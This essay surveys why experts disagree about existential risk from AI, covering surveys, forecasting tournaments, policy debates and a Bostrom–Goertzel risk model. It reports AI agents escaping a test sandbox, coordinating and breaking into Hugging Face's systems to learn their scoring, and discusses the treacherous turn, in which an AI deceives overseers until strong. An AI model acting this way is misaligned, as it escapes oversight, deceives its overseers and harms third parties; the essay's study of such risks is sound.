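AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. This time the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

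The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave them at least 25%.

As Portfolio notes, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and they may have been more or less worried than those who did.

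The wording of a question can also make a large difference. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave 2042 as the date by which this was 50% likely. (In 2016 they had said 2061.) But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. You'd expect the two dates to be close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. Answers to the three versions of the extinction question were much more consistent. But critics object to asking it at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the question's framing and reports the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes.

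*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked people whether they agreed with statements about AI risk, instead of asking them for probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, so the group doesn't simply divide into believers and deniers.

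Field found that opinions clustered into two outlooks. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Safety researchers mostly rejected the claim that people overstate the risks, giving it an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from the same fellowship program.

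The least concerned respondents also knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That might change some minds, but the survey can't show that it would, because people who already find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about practical machine learning.

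*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more experts about nearer and less extreme outcomes. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and designing weapons. Even with practical precautions, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance.

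These figures are high. If 24 risks each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The experts needn't believe the overall chance is that high, because the risks overlap a great deal. The study also set its threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction, at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, an amount of damage that a single hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarize what experts believe and that small changes to these definitions could have moved some risks above or below 10%.

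The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, keeps a panel of AI experts and checks their predictions over time. It also questions members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population, according to a *Bloomberg* article published in Greek by Insider.gr. Bloomberg's journalists called the panel the best attempt they knew of to forecast AI. They concluded that AI probably won't kill us all, but that the chance it will is still worryingly high.

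People who work on preventing catastrophes give some of the highest estimates. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people attending a summit on existential security in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A reader complained in a comment that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, told them to read memos by its leading figures, and then polled them. The estimates could still be right, but 59 people chosen this way provide much less evidence than 59 people who had reached their views independently.

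AI systems are an extreme case of the same problem. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk doesn't regard these as independent judgments, since the models probably repeat their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. Someone who asked several chatbots could easily conclude that experts agree on 10%.

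### Eight weeks of discussion

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about catastrophic risk from AI. It recruited 22 of them for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify the source of their disagreement. The concerned group was 11 experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

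Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year.

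The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the skeptics', and some of the change had nothing to do with the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

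Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. They also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could, among other things, avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

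To see why even a good crux does so little, suppose a concerned participant has a credence of 25% in a catastrophe. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030, which would lower her credence to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, she will move to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Now suppose a skeptic starts at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming event. His estimate would rise to 3.4% if the event happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. Each of them thinks the event they are watching for probably won't happen, and if neither event happens, they will end up slightly further apart than they started.

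The participants disagreed much more about the longer term. They differed on how long it would take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants noted that when humans arrived on a new continent, many of its large mammals died out, and they expected something more intelligent than humans to be similarly dangerous. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

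The two groups agreed more when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. When asked about the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many skeptics also considered their estimates for 2100 worryingly high. But the Institute had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so the project can't show how common either view is among experts.

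The table shows how much the questions in these studies differed.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 10% |
| Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or comparable harm within five years, from dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
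| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100, because of AI | Median 20% |
| Skeptical participants, 2023 | The same | Median 0.12% |

If AI systems held all the power but billions of people still lived comfortably, that could count as a catastrophe in the first row, but not in the last two. Someone could therefore give AI Impacts a high probability and the Forecasting Research Institute a low one without contradicting themselves.

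### Where the arguments part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied public debate to find the source of the dispute. They used several language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI from 2018 to early 2026. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. They then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, more than 9,000 pairs in all, to find premises that couldn't both be true.

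Opponents disagreed about some kinds of premise more often than others, even after accounting for how common each kind was. The figures below exclude any disagreement that would disappear if the speakers resolved another one.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgments | 17% | 11% |

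Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as spam filters do with spam. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligent system forever to building a perpetual motion machine, and stresses that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. But Field reports that LeCun considers the chance of catastrophe effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

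The podcast's guests aren't a random sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be the real reason for their beliefs. Language models also did most of the sorting. Two human reviewers checked whether the models had extracted 200 arguments faithfully and had no reservations about 196 of them, but that is easier than deciding where two arguments conflict. Still, the adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion by having opponents question each other for weeks, so the finding doesn't depend on a single method.

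### The forecasts that have come due

Events can help settle disputes over forecasts and causes, and a few relevant forecasts have already come due. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the institute chose experts because they had studied the dangers and superforecasters because they had good forecasting records over short periods. By the end, the experts' estimates of existential risk from AI were roughly ten times as high as the superforecasters'.

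By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

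| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but not well. If you multiply the probabilities in each column, the four results together were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But that treats the results as independent, and anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. If you count the results as a single piece of evidence of average strength, the factor is only about 3.

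Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a group of educated members of the public. Individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

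The same participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this time that made their errors larger.

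People have overestimated AI too. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The tournament's results come from a few years in which AI improved unusually fast, so forecasters who expect rapid progress may look more accurate than they would over a longer period.

The most accurate participants did not agree about the long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various dangers by 2100, so neither the worried nor the unworried can yet claim that the better forecasters are on their side. The result is weak evidence that no connection exists, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill, and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

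The next large batch of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One concerns whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks). In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts 9%. The result will be another test of forecasts about how fast AI progresses, but the two sides in the adversarial collaboration also disagreed about other matters. None of the results reported so far shows whether a system far more capable than people would have dangerous goals, or whether anyone could stop it.

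### What AI agents did in 2026

Some evidence about how AI systems behave came from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them. According to Insider.gr, the researchers running the test hadn't known what was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

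These incidents show that present AI agents working towards a narrow goal can ignore the limits people set, coordinate in large numbers and do real damage outside a test. In 2025, 37% of Field's respondents had agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals or drives of their own. The agents may have had no goal beyond a good score, but they were much harder to control than the word "tool" suggests.

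It is harder to say how often agents behave like this, because the news covers incidents but not the tests in which every agent stays where it should. These agents were also taking a hacking test, which may have made them more inclined to break into things than agents doing bookkeeping.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether a catastrophe will follow. Someone who agrees with LeCun can point out that people discovered the attack, investigated it and can now guard against the next one, and a supporter of Yampolskiy can reply that the people in charge noticed too late and that a more capable system might not leave them time to recover. An incident supports one side over the other only if that side thought it more likely in advance, which is hard to establish afterwards unless people wrote down their forecasts.

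### How opinion changed in 2026

According to Insider.gr, people who predicted disaster from AI had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. By September they were in the news again. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with humanity's future. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, agreed with much of the warning and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

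Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed.

Soon afterwards, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, without giving a timeframe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years if nobody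 regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown.

These people know a lot about the latest systems, and AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few researchers like them. But they aren't a representative sample either. SMARTmania explains that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams were overrepresented. Their employers may also have an interest in making AI sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

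Some experts may have changed what they say in public more than what they believe. Christiano described a change in his view of the near future. Hubinger wrote that people at his company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", which sounds more like a long-held opinion. Other prominent researchers haven't changed their views. According to the French magazine Alliancy, LeCun was still arguing in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

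The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it highly plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% thought it not at all plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, perhaps in the same survey.

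But 48.5% of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to have a fairly good or very good effect on humanity in the long run, and only 9.7% expected an extremely bad one. Most also thought the main dangers would come from how people use AI rather than from losing control of it. It is hard to tell from this survey whether the summer's events changed researchers' minds, because Cybernews and AI Impacts asked different questions, and AI Impacts collected its latest answers a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face.

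## Whether to defer, suspend or judge for oneself about AI risk

Kornblith's rule is to follow an overwhelming majority of experts if they have a record of getting such questions right, and otherwise to suspend belief. To apply it to AI, you first need to know who the experts are and exactly which claim they disagree about.

### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but most of the people Field surveyed were barely familiar with one of the basic ideas in AI safety. Safety researchers know the arguments about catastrophe much better, but many of them probably chose this work because they were already worried. Superforecasters have the best records, though mostly on questions that were resolved within a year or so. People with different strengths can still be peers, so members of all three groups might be peers. But nobody knows how much weight to give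 familiarity with the arguments compared with a good record on other questions.

*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a post by a doctoral student who studies the subject, gives the most weight to people who clearly have relevant expertise and have considered the arguments against their own position, especially if they disagree with their close colleagues. The opinion of a researcher who agrees with everyone else at the same institute adds little. The student also looks for points that skeptics concede, and thinks they concede many of the worriers' claims. These are sensible checks on independence that you can use without first deciding who is right, though an independent expert may still be inaccurate.

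Much of the dispute may not be technical. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, who doubt it. Fisher and Severini think the two camps differ over whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will keep accelerating. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually stops improving quickly, but he thinks a new one always takes over and improves even faster, so overall progress stays exponential. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly from the growth of coal mining and predicted that by 2025 technological progress would look like a straight line to infinity.

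An expert on neural networks has no special training in judging whether Kurzweil has understood this history, so Fisher and Severini want a wider range of experts in the debate. That seems right, but historians have no track record of predicting technology either. They would add new arguments, but their opinions would also be untested.

Asking an AI system about AI risk does not avoid the problem of choosing which people to trust, because language models' estimates of the risk are not independent of the experts'. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, meaning that its answers can deserve trust whether or not it counts as an expert. They think it may be possible to be both an expert and a scientific instrument. But even a good instrument needs to be checked against known results, and nobody has any for AI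 catastrophe.

### Three different claims

People often run these claims together:

1. Advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The probability that it will is above some small threshold, such as 1%.
3. Particular precautions against it are worth their cost.

Most AI researchers seem to reject the first claim, since their median estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%. Most seem to accept the second, since about half of them gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. Opinion on the third depends on the precaution. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems.

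You can suspend belief about the first claim and still accept the other two, just as the factory owner could install drains without believing that the hill would collapse. You can also accept the second claim and reject the third if you think the proposed precautions wouldn't work. Even someone certain of catastrophe would have no reason to take a precaution that couldn't prevent it.

### What a consensus would need

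A majority for the second claim would be strong evidence if AI researchers had a good record on similar questions. But the forecasts that can be checked so far were mostly about how fast AI would improve, not how dangerous it would be. The researchers also read each other's work, and many belong to the same communities, so their opinions are correlated.

Agreement between people who started out on opposite sides would be better evidence. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) offers some, bringing together defenders of a scenario of very rapid AI progress and their critics. They agree that AI will mostly behave like an ordinary tool until someone develops strong artificial general intelligence, and that it will still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. But this agreement mostly covers the period before the systems that worry people would exist.

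In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI policy has no genuine process for forming a scientific consensus. An international report by 96 experts summarizes the evidence, but he thinks forming a consensus is a separate task. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) forms consensus by discussion instead of voting. Its scientists attach standard terms for uncertainty to their conclusions and record disagreements they can't resolve. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to try something similar, though he admits that the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry.

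A better procedure could show how much AI researchers agree and why, but it couldn't replace the missing feedback. AI researchers have nothing like the long records of temperatures and greenhouse gases that the IPCC's scientists had to discuss.

The blog Planned Obsolescence offers more hope that a consensus will come in time. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty years to reach even a rough consensus. AI researchers may be quicker, since they constantly get new systems to study. But the rapid change in AI also makes research harder. After the research group METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down a little, it tried to study newer tools. Some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do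 their normal tasks without AI.

### Withholding a verdict

The student who wrote about epistemic modesty puts the probability at 5% to 95% that AI will match or exceed people at tasks such as strategy and scientific research within 10 to 40 years. If it does, the probability of a permanent catastrophe might be from 0.1% to 95%. Multiplying the two low figures together, and the two high figures together, gives an overall probability of catastrophe from 0.005% to about 90%.

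The best argument for such a wide range is that the available data are about today's AI, whereas people are worried about what comes later. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a projection from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that projection would describe only today's technology.

A range this wide is a poor guide to action, even if it honestly reflects someone's uncertainty, because a precaution that makes sense at 90% may be a waste of money at 0.005%. The student accepts this and has made it a research topic, because governments and companies have to decide what to do even if nobody can narrow the range.

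### Whether the probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can base a probability only on past cases, a theory or personal judgment. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of past accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. Astronomers can calculate how often huge asteroids strike because they have observed many small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for governments to restrict people's freedom because of probabilities that forecasters can't justify.

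Forecasters could instead point to their records, but Narayanan and Kapoor think you can't tell from records who is good at estimating tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another never goes below 1% but otherwise does the same. They calculate that you would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be confident that the first would do better on the squared-error score that weather researchers use.

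The number is that large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. So you could probably catch someone who exaggerated the risk of ordinary rare events, such as severe earthquakes. The stronger part of the argument is that you still couldn't tell whether they also exaggerated the risk from AI.

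Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster may give a higher figure to avoid that penalty. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low because, in their view, people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions should have to defend them.

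In reply to the essay, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepts this criterion but thinks the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

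Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to record forecasts, but a weaker reason to base policy on forecasts that nobody has been able to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor still seem to stand by the essay, since *At a glance*, a guide to their work that includes essays from August 2026, lists it among their foundational ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) sets out their policy more clearly. They accept that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks and perhaps biological weapons, but they would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI companies. For example, hospitals could use AI to find weaknesses in their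 own systems, and suppliers could check orders for synthetic biology more carefully.

They argue that restrictions would work badly because AI has no hard-to-get ingredient like enriched uranium, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They also point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals. The government later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

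Resilience is a good answer to criminal misuse of AI, the essay's main concern, but it is less clear that it would help against a system that nobody could control. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that his framework applies unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he calls threats to humanity's existence a valid concern, but he expects better AI to take decades to affect the world because there are so many obstacles in the way. Many people who fear a catastrophe expect the kind of discontinuity that his framework excludes.

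### Whether to weigh the arguments yourself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think advanced AI will kill everyone unless people stop developing it. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that the scale of disagreement among experts is a sign of an immature field, and advise readers to assess both sides' arguments for themselves.

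Yudkowsky and Soares add that immaturity in a field is usually reassuring. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near being able to build a nuclear bomb. But AI companies train systems without understanding how those systems work inside, so they can build something powerful before they know what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast AI researchers with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who they think would all have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic.

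Superintelligent AI is an untested technology, so a closer comparison than a war with known weapons is the fear, raised by the physicist Edward Teller in 1942, that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it wouldn't, and they had good reason to trust the calculation because physicists already had well-tested theories of how atomic nuclei behave. Nobody could do a similar calculation for superintelligent AI, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point about immaturity.

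However, you would expect experts in an immature field to disagree even if what they were working on was harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the disagreement doesn't prove their thesis. The disagreement also makes their confidence harder to justify, because their arguments about superintelligence have had no more feedback than anyone else's.

Their advice to weigh the arguments has a similar weakness. If no group of experts has a relevant track record, you have no duty to defer to any of them, but like Fred, you have no track record on the question yourself. After reading both sides, you might have a leaning, in Barnett's sense. That could be a good reason to study one possibility more closely, but it wouldn't justify anything like certainty about extinction.

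### Whether uncertainty supports caution

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that people can support precautions without first settling the dispute. He sees no barrier in principle to artificial superintelligence and thinks people will build it eventually. In his view, nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, so people should assign at least a 1% chance to its arrival within ten years. He argues that if nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it, superintelligence already poses a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment. He concludes that this risk deserves urgent research and investment in precautions.

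His 1% is the chance that people will build a technology that might be fatal, so the chance of a catastrophe within the decade is lower. If you thought humanity had a 90% chance of surviving superintelligence, the risk would be 0.1%. Chappell could reply that even a 0.1% chance of human extinction is worth taking seriously, since few people would board a plane with a 0.1% chance of crashing.

Critics can object that rapid progress in a young field doesn't show that its most ambitious goal is near. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer might do, and nobody completed a general-purpose electronic computer until about a century later. But Chappell's argument needs only a small probability. The long wait doesn't show that it would have been unreasonable in 1843 to give a 1% chance to a great breakthrough within ten years.

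A more serious objection is that peers also dispute the second claim. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the skeptics' was 0.12%, so the two groups fall on opposite sides of a 1% threshold. If you should suspend belief about the first claim because informed people disagree, it seems you should also suspend belief about the second.

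Even if both groups get equal weight, the answer depends on how their figures are combined. Averaging the two figures gives about 10%, roughly six times the 1.7% from averaging the logarithms of their odds. Multiplying their odds gives 0.03%, but this is hard to defend because multiplying only makes sense if the groups have independent evidence and 50% was a sensible starting probability.

The objection loses some of its force when the threshold is very low. Suppose a precaution would remove a fraction *r* of the risk, a catastrophe would cost *L* lives, and the precaution would use up resources that could otherwise have saved *C* lives. Counting only expected lives, it is worthwhile if the probability *p* of a catastrophe satisfies

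*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

Let *L* be 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive now, and suppose the precaution removes a tenth of the risk. If it causes 40,000 deaths, the threshold is 0.005%, and both groups' medians are far above that. If it causes 20 million deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, the threshold is 2.5%, and the medians are on opposite sides of it.

So people who disagree about the risk can still agree about cheap precautions, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million should reject even the cheaper one. The calculation also assumes that the precaution works. If a policy would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear some restrictions would, *r* is negative, and a higher probability of catastrophe makes the policy look worse. You need evidence about the policy itself to get from the second claim to the third.

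### Breaking a disagreement into parts

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, divide the risk into steps to see where Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagree.

Bostrom warns of a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak, so that people won't reprogram it, and then takes over once it is strong enough. Goertzel expects that a system with bad values would reveal them before it learned to lie well, which Baum and colleagues call the *sordid stumble*. Bostrom also expects more difficulty than Goertzel does in giving a system acceptable values, and thinks that a system with bad ones would try to keep them. Goertzel thinks superintelligent systems may all develop similar values, which could be better than the ones they started with.

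Baum and colleagues turned these positions into probabilities. The numbers are their own rough interpretations, as are the weights.

| Step towards catastrophe | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the system | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It doesn't develop safe goals by itself | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

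At the first step, the weighted average of the two men's figures is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the second step and 0.905 for the third, so the combined probability of a catastrophe is

0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

The figure of 0.25 isn't a good estimate of the real risk, and Baum and colleagues warn that it could be several orders of magnitude too high. They set three other probabilities in their model to 1 for convenience, including the probability that anyone builds a self-improving system. They also assume that one of the two men is right at each step.

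The model is more useful for showing which evidence would matter. Bostrom's figure is about five times Goertzel's, and the largest part of that difference comes from the second step. If experiments showed how hard it is to give a system safe goals, and both men accepted the result, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 2.3.

The model also shows how people can agree about a danger but disagree about what to do. Bostrom would isolate a superintelligence project from the outside world. Goertzel thinks a system would be safer if it interacted with many people, because it could learn what they value. Strong isolation might therefore reduce the risk at the first step and increase it at the second.

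### Recombinant DNA

Biologists have faced a somewhat similar dispute. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume.

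They had no evidence that the work had harmed anyone, but they couldn't show that it was safe. They ranked experiments by how dangerous each might be, without settling on a probability, and recommended stricter precautions for the worse ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and many also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them.

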